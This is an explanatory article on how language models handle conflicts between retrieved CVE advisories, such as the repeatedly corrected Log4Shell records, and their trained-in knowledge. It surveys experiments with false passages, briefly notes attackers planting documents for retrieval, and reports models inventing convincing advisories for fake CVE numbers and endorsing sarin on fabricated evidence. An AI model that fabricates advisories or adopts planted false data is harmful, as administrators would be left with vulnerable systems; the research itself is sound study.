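# Conflicts between retrieved vulnerability data and a language model's trained-in knowledge

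## How a retrieved advisory and a model's memory come to disagree

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. When asked about a software flaw, it can draw on two sources. One is its trained-in knowledge, which papers also call parametric knowledge or memory, and which covers whatever the model can state without being given a document. The other is text supplied with the question, such as a security notice that a search program has just fetched. Security assistants commonly combine the two because new flaws appear every day and a model's training stops at a fixed date.

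When a retrieved advisory and a model's memory disagree, the model can fail in two ways. It can follow a false advisory even though its own knowledge was correct or gave reason for doubt (wrong deference), or it can keep a false or outdated memory even though the advisory was correct (wrong override). Either way, an administrator who asks which version of a library is safe gets a wrong version number, and the answer may not show which failure produced it.

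### The fields of a vulnerability record

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly reported flaw a number and a public entry, called a CVE record. *ProveRAG* (Fayyazi, Hoyos Trueba and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at over 300,000 since 1999, including over 40,000 from 2024. The core of a record is a paragraph of description, the product, the affected versions, and links. The links can lead to advisories, in which a vendor, project or database sets out which versions have the flaw and what to do about it. *CVE-2021-44228*, a machine-readable record from MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the CVE list, links to advisories from Cisco, NetApp, SonicWall, Oracle and Debian, among others. One flaw therefore produces many documents, and each publisher revises its own.

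The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) copies CVE records and adds a weakness type, a machine-readable list of affected product versions, and a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. To score a flaw, an analyst fills in a short list of properties, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, how difficult the attack is, and how it affects the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A fixed formula converts this list, called the "vector", into the score.

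Vendors use much the same fields. Each entry on *Security*, the Apache Software Foundation's page of flaws in its logging tools, includes a summary, a score with its vector, the affected and fixed versions, a description and advice. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, separately keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, and other databases copy that status into their own entries.

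Any of these fields can change after publication. In the case of Log4Shell nearly all of them did.

### Log4Shell and its corrections

Log4j is a Java library that programs use to write log messages. In December 2021 Apache, which maintains it, disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2021-44228, known as Log4Shell. Log4j expanded certain expressions inside the text it was logging. An attacker who got such an expression into a log message, for instance by typing it into a web form, could make Log4j load and run code from a server the attacker chose. Apache gave the flaw a severity score of 10.0.

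Apache's issue tracker entry *LOG4J2-3214* still contains the first advice, which was to upgrade to release 2.15.0 or later or, from release 2.10 on, to set the property `log4j2.formatMsgNoLookups` to true. Bechler (2021), in *Re: CVE-2021-44228*, quoted the same setting on the oss-security mailing list on 10 December, along with the alternative of deleting the JndiLookup class from the library file.

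Within days Apache had withdrawn its recommendation of both the release and the setting. On 14 December Hilliard (2021), in *Re: Log4j mitigation*, told a mailing list of network operators that the setting was no longer sufficient under the revised advisory and that the release to install was 2.16.0, not 2.15.0. An older and fuller security page on the project's staging site gives Apache's reasons. The setting stopped Log4j from expanding lookups in ordinary log messages, but other code paths still expanded them, for example in programs that call `Logger.printf("%s", userInput)`. Release 2.15.0 remained open to attack wherever the logging configuration used a Context Lookup, a placeholder that copies a value such as a login name into the log line. Deleting the class was the only early workaround Apache still recommended, and it warned that even this left some misuse of lookups possible.

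Apache filed the flaw in 2.15.0 as a new vulnerability, CVE-2021-45046, and that record soon needed correcting too. Its first title described a denial-of-service flaw, which lets an attacker crash a program. Walton (2021) still used that title in *Re: CVE-2021-45046* on 15 December, when he asked which configuration triggered the flaw. Security researchers then found ways to run code on 2.15.0. The table compares the early and later versions of the record, using Apache's notes, the change history in NVD's *CVE-2021-45046*, and the exploitation entry in CIRCL's *CVE-2021-45046* (2021), a copy of the record on the site of Luxembourg's incident response centre.

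| Field of CVE-2021-45046 | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Effect, in title and description | Denial of service | Remote code execution |
| CVSS score | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| Upper end of the affected range in NVD | Below 2.15.0 | Below 2.16.0 |
| Weakness type in NVD | CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data | CWE-917, expression language injection |
| CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws | Not listed | Listed from 1 May 2023 |

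The attack conditions are the same in both CVSS vectors. The attack comes over a network, is difficult to carry out, and requires no privileges or user action. Only the damage ratings changed. Loss of confidentiality and integrity went from none to high, loss of availability went from low to high, and the effect now spread beyond the vulnerable component. OSV's *CVE-2021-45046* (2021), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, has the revised score of 9.0. NVD's early range of affected versions is the stranger error, since it ended just below 2.15.0, and the record was created because the fix in 2.15.0 was incomplete. A scanner that relied on that range would have reported 2.15.0 as unaffected.

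Release 2.16.0 was also vulnerable. Apache's 2.17.0 release fixed a crash caused by infinite recursion, and 2.17.1 fixed another code-execution flaw, CVE-2021-44832. GCVE's *CVE-2021-44832* (2021) lists 28 December as that record's publication date. The right release to install had changed three times in eighteen days.

The public pages still disagree. In October 2026, Apache's entry for CVE-2021-44228 lists 2.15.0 as the fixed version and advises upgrading to it. Readers have to go to the separate entry for CVE-2021-45046 to learn that the fix was incomplete. The description in NVD's *CVE-2021-44228* lists versions through 2.15.0 as vulnerable. For CVE-2021-44832, the same Apache page gives 2.17.0 as the fix, while the CVE record, updated in May 2026, and an older Apache page, *Important: Security Vulnerability CVE-2021-44832*, both give 2.17.1. Version 2.17.1 is very probably right, because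 the older page ties the fix to a setting introduced in that version.

A smaller outdated detail may do more harm. Apache at first said that attackers could exploit CVE-2021-45046 through a second kind of placeholder, written `%X` or `%mdc`, but later withdrew that claim as incorrect. NVD's description still includes it, and so does INCIBE's *CVE-2021-45046* (2021), the copy at Spain's national cybersecurity institute, last modified in October 2025. Yet Apache recommends switching to `%X` to address the recursion flaw. An assistant relying on either description could warn a team against the change Apache recommends, and an assistant that counted sources would find that most repeat the withdrawn claim.

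### How a document reaches the model

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the usual way of joining a search system to a language model, determines which of these pages the model sees. *Tug-of-War within A Decade* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides RAG into indexing, retrieval, augmentation and generation.

Indexing happens before anyone asks anything. A program cuts the document collection, the corpus, into chunks and passes each chunk through an embedding model. This turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. When a question comes in, the same embedding model turns it into a vector $q$, and the system scores every chunk $d$ for closeness, commonly by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

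$$\text{similarity}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The system sorts the chunks by this score and keeps the best $k$. It then pastes those $k$ texts into the prompt beside the question (augmentation), and the model writes its answer from the full prompt (generation).

In one set-up that Fayyazi and colleagues tested on CVE data, a single question could come with 10 retrieved chunks ($k = 10$) of up to 15,000 characters each, or 150,000 characters in total. They prompted the model to act as a cybersecurity expert, consider the relevant information provided, and explain how an attacker could exploit the given CVE and how to mitigate it. The prompt contains no instruction for when that information contradicts what the model has learned, so the way the model handles a contradiction comes from its training.

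Nothing in the similarity score measures whether a chunk is true or current. The early and the late description of CVE-2021-45046 have the same wording except for the phrase about the effect of an attack, so their vectors should lie almost on top of each other, and a corpus that holds both can return either. Vulnerability data has a further difficulty. As Zhou and colleagues point out, records with neighbouring CVE numbers often have similar content, and plain vector search mixes them up. They add a keyword score called BM25, weighting it at 0.75 against 0.25 for the vectors. BM25 rewards words that question and document share, and it rewards rare words most. The rarity weight of a word found in $n$ out of $N$ documents is

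$$\ln\!\left(\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}+1\right)$$

In a corpus of 200,000 records, a CVE number that appears in only one record gets a weight of about 11.8, while a word that appears in half of them gets about 0.7. The high weight on CVE numbers helps the system find the right record but not the right version of it, because the old and new texts carry the same number.

### How an early version stays in memory

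A model's training cutoff is the date its training data ends. Fayyazi and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, whose cutoffs were October and December 2023, and tested them on CVEs from 2024 so that neither model could have seen the records. A model has no memory of records that new, so a retrieved document can't contradict it. A conflict can arise only if a record existed before the cutoff and has another version. Zhou and colleagues count more than 30,000 changed or updated records over a decade.

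The simplest reason a model has only an early version of an advisory is that the correction came after its training cutoff. Apache published CVE-2026-34481, a flaw in how Log4j writes certain numbers, with release 2.25.4 as the fix. The fix missed some code paths, and Apache filed the remainder as CVE-2026-49844, fixed in 2.25.5 and 2.26.1. A model whose training data ended between the two notices could state that 2.25.4 solves the problem, because that data would not include the second notice.

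Log4Shell no longer fits this pattern, because current models were trained long after December 2021, on text that contains both the 2.15.0 advice and the 2.17.1 advice. Much of what people wrote in the first days presumably stayed online unedited, so the 2.15.0 advice may be more common in the training data. That is a guess about the web, but it means that a recent training cutoff alone does not guarantee that a model will reproduce the current advice.

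For general facts, too, *Conflicts in Texts*, a 2025 survey, lists updated information as a common cause of disagreement between prompt and memory. In the survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) name two main causes. One is "temporal misalignment", the gap between old training data and a changed world. The other is misinformation, including texts that attackers plant where a RAG system will retrieve them. They also observe that RAG cannot avoid such conflicts, because retrieving a new document doesn't change the model's parameters.

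### Where the contradiction sits

Xu and colleagues sort knowledge conflicts by the place where the contradiction lies, and papers from autumn 2026 still use their scheme.

In a context-memory conflict, the text in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. For example, the prompt might contain a corrected advisory that gives version 2.16.0, when the model would have answered 2.15.0 without the advisory.

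In an inter-context conflict, two texts in the same prompt contradict each other, as Apache's page and the CVE record do over 2.17.0. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) tests this on 5,781 samples of general text. All seven models tested fell short, and they consistently favored whichever evidence came earlier in the prompt. If this bias carries over to vulnerability data, the order in which a RAG system inserts its chunks could determine which advisory the model follows.

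In an intra-memory conflict, a model gives different answers to differently worded versions of the same question, even without a retrieved document. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes this mainly to contradictory information in the training data. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which models showed more uncertainty about disputable facts than about settled ones. The facts in a much-revised CVE record may count as disputable, though the experiment did not use any such records.

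Here, "memory" means the knowledge a model acquired in training. Some AI agents also keep notes between sessions that their developers call memory, but the agent reads those notes through its prompt, so they count as context. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) accordingly treats a conflict between an agent's stored notes and its written procedures as a special case of inter-context conflict.

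A single question about Log4Shell can involve all three conflicts at once. Two retrieved pages can disagree with each other, one or both can contradict the model's memory, and the model's own answer can vary with the wording of the question. Most of the experiments test only one document against one stable memory, because otherwise researchers couldn't tell what changed the answer.

### Right and wrong on either side

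When the document and the model's memory disagree, which one to follow depends on which is correct, and there are four combinations of correct and incorrect.

| | Memory correct | Memory wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Document correct** | Normally no conflict | Keeping the memory is a wrong override |
| **Document wrong** | Following the document is a wrong deference | Neither source has the answer |

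Suppose the model has learned the `formatMsgNoLookups` setting as the fix for Log4Shell, but the search returns a later advisory in which Apache withdrew it as a mitigation. If the model still recommended the setting, it would wrongly override the advisory and leave servers open to attack.

A model can wrongly defer to a retrieved advisory even when no attacker is involved. A search for CVE-2021-44228 can return only Apache's current entry, which advises upgrading to Log4j 2.15.0, while the model has learned that the series of fixes ended at 2.17.1. The entry is accurate about the first release that addressed this CVE, but a model that copies it to answer which version is safe will be wrong, despite having learned a better answer in training.

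When the document and the model's memory are both wrong, choosing either gives a wrong answer. For example, a forum post from the first weekend after disclosure may recommend a configuration setting while the model remembers Log4j 2.15.0 as the fix. The disagreement is at least a warning, but if both give 2.15.0, the error appears to be confirmed. Two correct sources can also seem to conflict when the Java version is left out, because the fix for CVE-2021-45046 was 2.16.0 for Java 8 and 2.12.2 for Java 7.

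The table leaves out the case in which the model has no memory of the record, which is normal for anything published after the training cutoff. The model can still be wrong to defer to a retrieved document then, but only in the weaker sense that its general knowledge gave reason for doubt. For example, the document might attribute a famous Java flaw to a program that contains no Java.

A model can wrongly override a correct document or wrongly defer to an incorrect one. Both errors are hard to prevent because they start from the same conflict, in which the document has one version number, the model's memory has another, and nothing shows which is correct. If a developer only makes the model more likely to follow documents, wrong overrides become rarer but wrong deference becomes more common. Making it less likely to follow them does the reverse. To reduce both errors, the system needs further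 evidence about which source is likely to be right.

### How researchers measure a conflict

In the standard experiment, the experimenter first asks a model a question with nothing retrieved to get its closed-book answer, then asks again with a contradicting text in the prompt and records which of the two answers the model gives. Without the closed-book answer, the result is hard to interpret, because a model that repeats a false text may never have had the right answer in memory. Xu and colleagues therefore warn that a ready-made set of conflicts has to be filtered for each model, since a text that contradicts one model's memory may agree with another's.

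Models tend to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question suggests, so the answer to a single question is poor evidence of what they have learned. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) therefore counted something as the model's knowledge only if the model gave the same answer under every wording of the prompt and also rejected the alternatives. They still treat the result as a lower bound on what the model knows. They then used three kinds of passage: one that agreed with the model's answer, one that plausibly contradicted it, and one that contradicted it implausibly. In most of the tasks, the model gave an explanation and then picked one of four options.

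They also varied the instructions, and found that the passage influenced GPT-5.2 even when it was told to rely on its memory, and that its memory influenced it even when it was told to rely on the passage. When the model had to answer from its own knowledge and treat the passage as a distraction, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. When it had to answer from the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with an agreeing passage.

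These were general questions, many with more than one acceptable answer, and the plausible contradictions came from genuine sources. The figures therefore measure how far a passage moves a model from its earlier answer, not how often the model ends up wrong. Other experiments introduce a known falsehood, either by changing one name or number in a true passage or by having a language model write a whole false passage. For a Log4j advisory, the first method might change 2.16.0 to 2.15.0, and the second might produce a complete notice that falsely claims the older release is safe and gives a reason.

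An experimenter can measure how often a model wrongly defers to a retrieved document by supplying one known to be false and counting only questions the model answered correctly beforehand. Attack studies usually report a looser measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of all targeted questions that get the attacker's answer, whether or not the model answered them correctly beforehand. To measure how often a model wrongly overrides a document, the experimenter needs a document that is certainly correct. The current official record is the obvious choice for vulnerability data, but an experimenter testing with CVE-2021-44832 would first have to decide between Apache's 2.17.0 and the CVE record's 2.17.1.

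## Experiments with false documents on general facts

The experiments that show when a model follows a false document mostly tested facts about capital cities, film producers and drug doses. None used CVE records, so their implications for advisories are predictions until someone repeats the experiments on vulnerability data.

In 2021, researchers found that models ignored false documents, but by 2023 they found that models followed them. Both the models and the way researchers wrote the false text had changed by then, and a change in the writing alone can reverse the result for the same model.

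### Swapped names and invented passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, started from questions whose answer was a name, a place, a date or a number. They took the passage that contained the answer and replaced the answer wherever it occurred, so that one passage now had the United States declaring war on Taiwan in April 1917. They gave question and passage to T5, an early language model that they had trained further on one of two question sets, Natural Questions or NewsQA. To summarise the outcome they used the memorization ratio

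$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the model gave the original answer and $p_s$ the share on which it gave the substitute. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither.

The model trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. It went back to the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and the model trained on NewsQA did so in up to 75%. On questions whose answers had occurred in training, the proportion of original answers also rose with model size, from under 15% for the smallest T5 (60 million parameters) to at least 50% for the largest (11 billion).

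In one comparison, the ratio was 27.1% for test questions whose answers had appeared in the training set and 1.5% for the rest. T5 may not have known the answers to the unfamiliar questions, because Longpre and colleagues required only that it could answer them when shown the original passage. The less relevant the passages used in training were, the more often T5 later ignored the altered passage. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, the 27.1% fell to 1.9%. The model they had tested before this change had practised certain answers in training and had learned not to rely on its search results.

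Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, tested eight larger models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, with false passages. They first recorded each model's answer without any documents, along with a background paragraph it wrote. Then they chose a conflicting answer and had ChatGPT write from scratch a passage supporting it. In one such passage, the capital of the Kingdom of France is Néma. It cites the French government's website and places the royal palace in Néma.

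A separate classifier checked that each passage supported its answer. Xie and colleagues also dropped every question on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background paragraph, because they could learn little about conflicts from such an unstable memory. For GPT-4, this left 9,544 questions about people, places and works, and 1,356 yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning.

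Xie and colleagues also ran the older method, which swaps names in a passage, on the same models. The models mostly answered from memory, even though the instructions told them to answer from the passage. When an invented passage was the only evidence, they readily followed it. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the swap leaving the rest of the passage intact. In their example, the altered passage says that London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. Nearly all the other words in such a passage still point to the original answer, whereas an invented passage has no such leftovers.

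The explanation is plausible, but invented passages also supply reasons and fictitious sources, so the comparison can't isolate which factor is responsible. A Log4j advisory with only its release number changed would contain the same kind of leftover text, because it would still explain why 2.15.0 was inadequate.

Su, Zhang and colleagues ran a larger test in 2024, *CONFLICTBANK*. They used Llama-3-70B to write false passages in the style of encyclopedias, books and news, and gave them to twelve models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. When given a single false passage, all twelve had memorization ratios below 50%. For Llama-2-70B, the ratio was 9.45% with plain misinformation and 7.77% when the false claim carried a future date, as if the fact had changed. It was 3.73% when the passage described someone else of the same name, though a model that follows such a passage has arguably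 made no mistake.

Adding a second passage that agreed with the model's memory raised all twelve ratios above 50%, and Llama-2-70B's to about 65%. Xie and colleagues had seen the same effect and called it confirmation bias. In a RAG system, the harm a false page does therefore depends partly on what else the search returns, which attackers can also exploit.

### How far the false value is from the true one

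In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) altered the true answer to varying degrees, because a yes-or-no verdict on whether models follow false documents hides a lot of variation. GPT-4o wrote their nearly 1,300 questions from source pages: 249 about drug doses, 238 about figures in news reports, 191 about Olympic records, and 200 each about years, personal names and places.

For doses, records and news figures, the researchers multiplied the correct number by each of ten factors between 0.1 and 10. They moved years by up to a century in either direction. They changed names and places in three steps. For example, Bob Green became Rob Greene, then the invented Bilgorn Grevalle, then Blob Lawnface. They put each false value into an otherwise unchanged passage and used a standard prompt from popular RAG software.

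The table gives results for six models of that period. The first three columns of figures cover cases where the model's memory was right and the document was wrong, and the last column covers the reverse.

| Model | Followed the false document | Kept the correct memory | Gave neither answer | Followed a correct document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
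| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% | 84.1% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o followed correct documents equally often, but GPT-4o followed false ones about twice as often as Claude Opus did. At least on questions like these, a model can therefore become better at rejecting false documents while still accepting correct ones just as often.

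Converted to the memorization ratio, ClashEval's figures range from 27% for GPT-3.5 to 65% for Claude Opus, well above the 9.45% that Su and colleagues measured for Llama-2-70B. The comparison is loose because the models and questions differ and many of ClashEval's values were deliberately absurd. Still, the difference is in the direction Xie and colleagues would expect, because ClashEval changed one fact and left the surrounding text unchanged.

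The models adopted a false value less often the further it was from the correct one. For alterations of the same size, Claude Opus followed the document 30% less often than GPT-4o did. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, while the original source gave 30 mg. It accepted a document that said 45 mg but answered 20 mg when the document said 300 mg. When asked what year a congressman became chairman of a House committee, it accepted a date eleven years too early but not one in 2053.

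A model that rejected the document did not always return to its closed-book answer. GPT-4o's closed-book answer for one man's birthplace was Kharkiv. When a passage gave the birthplace as "Simpsonsopolis", GPT-4o answered Simferopol, which was correct. It had apparently inferred the real name from the joke name.

Each rate in the table is an average across small and absurd alterations, so GPT-4o's rate for small alterations was presumably higher than 60.8%. Wu and colleagues point out that their documents contained far more errors than ordinary search results would, so these rates are not estimates of how often a deployed system goes wrong.

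### Confidence in the remembered answer

Wu and colleagues also asked whether a model that is surer of its memory is less likely to give it up. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each. Averaging the logarithms over the $n$ tokens of the closed-book answer gives a single measure of confidence:

$$p=\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

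These probabilities were available for three of the models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3. In all six subject areas, the higher the probability of the remembered answer, the less often the model followed the document. The fitted slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45. A rise in that probability from 20% to 90% would therefore reduce how often the model followed the document by between 7 and about 31 percentage points, depending on the subject area.

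GPT-4o's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. On personal names, its closed-book answers had an average probability of 84.7%, but only 44.5% of them were correct. On Olympic records, the average probability was 49.8% and 62.8% were correct. Because the model tends to keep confident answers when a document contradicts them, it is likely to keep confident wrong answers even when the document is correct.

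One experiment in *ClashEval* compared the model's answers with and without the document. It ranked each answer's average token probability against those of other answers given under the same condition, then kept the answer that ranked higher. With this method, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Across both kinds of conflict, its rate of wrong deference fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, but its rate of wrong overrides rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. (The 30.4% is half the figure in the table, apparently because it pools the two kinds of conflict.) For Llama-3, wrong overrides rose from 2.1% to 18.8%.

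Adding documents had a similar effect. When Wu and colleagues put four more passages from a similarity search next to the altered one, GPT-4o followed the false value in 38.3% of cases instead of 58.2%, and its use of correct documents fell only from 90.3% to 86.8%. Claude Opus's adoption of false values fell less, from 28.7% to 23.7%, and its adoption of true ones fell more, from 90.1% to 77.8%.

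### What this predicts for scores and version numbers

If the trend in *ClashEval* holds for vulnerability data, a model should follow a false CVSS score more often the closer it is to the score the model learned. A model that learned the revised score of 9.0 for CVE-2021-45046 should follow a document that gives 7.2 more often than one that gives 0.9. An outdated copy of the record, which gives the early score of 3.7, should fall between the two. That score is about 0.4 times the revised one, a ratio that *ClashEval* also tested. The model should follow a score of 8.9 most often, even though that change moves the flaw from "critical" to "high".

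Version numbers fit this pattern less well, because a false version number isn't necessarily more harmful the further it is from the correct one. A notice that recommends Log4j 21.6.0 names a release that doesn't exist, and a model is likely to reject it. A notice that recommends 2.15.0 instead of 2.16.0 is off by one digit, and Apache once gave that advice, so the model has probably seen it in training. A model is likely to follow the second notice far more often, although only that notice would leave an administrator with a vulnerable library that looks patched.

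The model's confidence should matter as well. A model will presumably assign high probability to the score of a famous flaw such as Log4Shell and low probability to the score of a flaw in a little-used plugin, so it should wrongly defer to false documents most often on obscure records. The size of this difference is hard to predict because the slopes on general facts differed more than fourfold.

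The results on coherence are harder to apply to vulnerability records. If an attacker or a careless editor changes a CVSS score but not its vector, the record contradicts itself, because the vector still produces the old score. But the leftover details in the Washington example have their effect through words that commonly appear together. To notice a wrong score, the model would have to calculate it with the CVSS formula or remember the score that vector usually produces. It seems unwise to count on the model doing either.

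### What the task asks for

In all of these experiments, the model answers a factual question. Sun and colleagues tested five open-weight models and GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025, and found that the effect of a conflict depends on the task. They built a separate test for each model from what that model had learned, so the tests range from 177 questions for OLMo2-7B to 7,250 for GPT-5.2.

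They gave the models the same conflicting facts in several tasks. In one, the model only had to copy the sentence that answered the question. In others, it had to answer from the passage alone or from memory alone. The table gives the scores of Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model tested on 4,250 questions. The copying scores measure overlap with the right sentence, and the other scores measure accuracy.

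| Task | Passage agrees with memory | Plausible contradiction | The same, with an explanation | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the relevant sentence | 78.4 | 79.5 | 82.8 | 81.2 |
| Answer from the passage only | 87.4 | 70.2 | 85.5 | 41.6 |
| Answer from memory only | 76.7 | 25.7 | 4.1 | 48.4 |

Conflict between the document and the model's trained-in knowledge made almost no difference to copying. Sun and colleagues treat that as good performance, which it is if the user wants to know what the document says, but the model also copies a false sentence as readily as a true one. A security assistant that extracts the "fixed in" field from an advisory does much the same task, so its trained-in knowledge would probably give little protection against a wrong version number.

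The explanation column is the most worrying part of the table. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite the plausible passages to give reasons for the contradicting answer. This restored nearly all the accuracy lost to the conflict when the task was to answer from the passage. When the task was to ignore the passage and answer from memory, accuracy fell from 25.7% without the reasons to 4.1% with them. Because both passages are plausible, this comparison is cleaner than the one between a clumsy swap and a fluent invention. It suggests that the reasons themselves make a model more likely to adopt the passage's answer.

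Adding reasons makes a passage longer, so Sun and colleagues also repeated the plain passage until it was about as long as the version with reasons. Repetition helped the models answer from the passage about as much as the explanations did, or more, and pulled them away from their memory less. On tasks with more than one valid answer, the remaining mistakes tended towards the answer that appeared most often in the prompt. Several copies of one vulnerability record, each from a different database, could have a similar effect, but these experiments did not test this.

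Sun and colleagues tested Mistral-7B with prompts ranging from a mild request to a strict order. On the memory-only task with a plausible contradiction, accuracy stayed between 15% and 23% however strict the prompt was.

Another experiment, closer to ordinary RAG, gave the model one passage that agreed with its memory and one that contradicted it. The right response was to report both answers. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 when the contradiction was plausible and 66.6 when it was implausible, no better than the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 60.2 and 67.1.

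The same bias can distort the measurements. Researchers often have a language model grade free-text answers against a reference answer. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with those of two people on 50 examples. On a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, the two people agreed at 0.90, and GPT-4o agreed with them at 0.79. In one case, an answer matched the reference, but GPT-4o refused to mark it correct because its advice was dangerous. Similarly, a grader trained on an outdated CVE record might mark down an assistant that correctly reported a revision.

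Task demands may also help explain a case that seems to break ClashEval's rule about implausible values. *Dangerous Medical Faithfulness*, an entry in the catalogue of the security-testing company Promptfoo, summarises *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, a preprint on fabricated medical evidence. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* tested nine models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on clinical questions that contained poisons, illegal drugs or nonsense items, with made-up evidence to match. One model compared the nerve agent sarin with a programme that helps patients manage their own illness. It concluded that the health improvement was the same and didn't mention that sarin kills people.

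Promptfoo gives no error rates and knows of no independent replication, and in the two other outputs it prints, the models answered only that the evidence was insufficient. The entry therefore shows that newer models can fail in this way, but not how often they do. The failure also differs a little from the ones in *ClashEval*, because the sarin trial never took place and so no model has a remembered result for it. A model has only general knowledge that should have raised doubt, and the question asked for a reading of the evidence, which is close to asking for an answer from the passage alone. An assistant summarising a CVE record published after the model's training cutoff is in much the same position.

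### How the claim is worded

Wording alone can also strengthen or weaken a false claim's influence on a model. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) replaced the true answers in 3,462 facts with false ones and expressed each false claim in 19 ways, producing 65,778 sentences. They tested these on 18 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

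After each sentence, the researchers asked the model two yes-or-no questions, one about the true answer and one about the false answer. They counted a model as persuaded only if it rejected the true answer and accepted the false one, and they used only facts for which it had answered both questions correctly beforehand. Two models were excluded because they answered too few of the questions correctly, which left 16 models. The researchers report the share of clear answers that followed the false claim, which is one minus the memorization ratio.

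Averaged over the models, six kinds of wording ranked as more persuasive than chance would explain: commands such as "remember that", formal language, appeals to authority, invitations to suppose something, emotional appeals, and the tone used with a small child. Four ranked as less persuasive: counterfactuals, questions, claims hedged with words like "might", and reports of what someone else believes.

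These were single sentences from a user rather than retrieved documents, so applying the results to advisories is a large extrapolation. An advisory is written formally, includes an instruction to upgrade, and is issued in the name of a vendor or a public database. If the ranking carries over, a false notice that copies this style would have three of the persuasive features, and a forum post that says a setting "might" be enough would be less persuasive. An honest early advisory would also be less persuasive if it hedges because the investigation is still under way.

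Du and colleagues found that larger Llama and Gemma models followed the false claims less than smaller ones did, while instruction-tuned Qwen3 models (those trained further to carry out requests) stayed highly receptive to them at most sizes. Instruction tuning generally made models less receptive, but the tuned version of Qwen3-8B followed the false claims 18.1% more often than the untuned one.

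Other experiments give conflicting results on the effect of model size. The largest T5 models kept their memory most often. In the tests by Su and colleagues with one supporting and one contradicting passage, the larger models in each family kept it less often, and Qwen1.5's ratio fell from 77% at 0.5 billion parameters to 60% at 72 billion. The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the conflict to one cause. For anyone choosing a model for a security assistant, though, size and general reputation are poor predictors of how a model will treat a false advisory. Du and colleagues found large differences even between models of similar size, with Llama 3 the least receptive of the three families.

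## What models recall about a CVE number, and what they do with the wrong record

In most experiments on general facts, researchers checked that the model recalled an answer before showing it a false document. With CVE records, it often isn't clear that the model recalls anything. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) reports a total of over 337,000 CVEs in March 2026, with about 248 new ones a day. At that rate, a model's training data lacks about 90,000 records a year after its cutoff. A few famous older records, such as Log4Shell, appear all over the web. Most older records concern a plugin or device that few people write about, and their numbers may appear in the training data only a handful of times or not at all.

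Several groups have tested models' recall of CVE records and related security data, so there is no need to extrapolate from other domains. The main limitation of these results is that the models are old (the newest is from 2025, and several are from 2022 or 2023) and some are small.

### Advisories written from a number alone

The most direct test is to give a model a CVE number and nothing else. In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) did this with ChatGPT between April and June 2024. They drew 100 real CVE numbers at random from GitHub's advisory database. They used a script to make up another 100 in the same format, such as CVE-2022-13790, and discarded any that NVD listed. For each number, they asked ChatGPT for a title, the product and versions, a severity, a weakness type, a publication date and a description.

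One person then judged whether a reader might take each of ChatGPT's advisories for a real one, and accepted 96 of the 100 for real CVE numbers and 97 of the 100 for invented numbers. The rejected ones had slips such as a publication year that didn't match the year in the CVE number. But the advisories for real numbers nearly always described a different flaw from the original. When the same person compared them with the originals, 95 were "totally different", three were "quite different" and two were "somewhat different".

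Abdullah and colleagues also asked ChatGPT whether the invented numbers were real or fake, and it flagged none as fake. They caution that this reflects a lack of expressed uncertainty rather than complete failure. Their prompt for writing advisories also told ChatGPT to return only the labelled fields, which left little room for it to say that it didn't know the number.

They then reversed the task and asked ChatGPT to name the CVE from the text of an advisory. It gave the right number for 94 of the 100 real advisories. For the advisories it had written from real numbers, it named the original number only once. For those it had written from invented numbers, it named an existing CVE in 10 cases.

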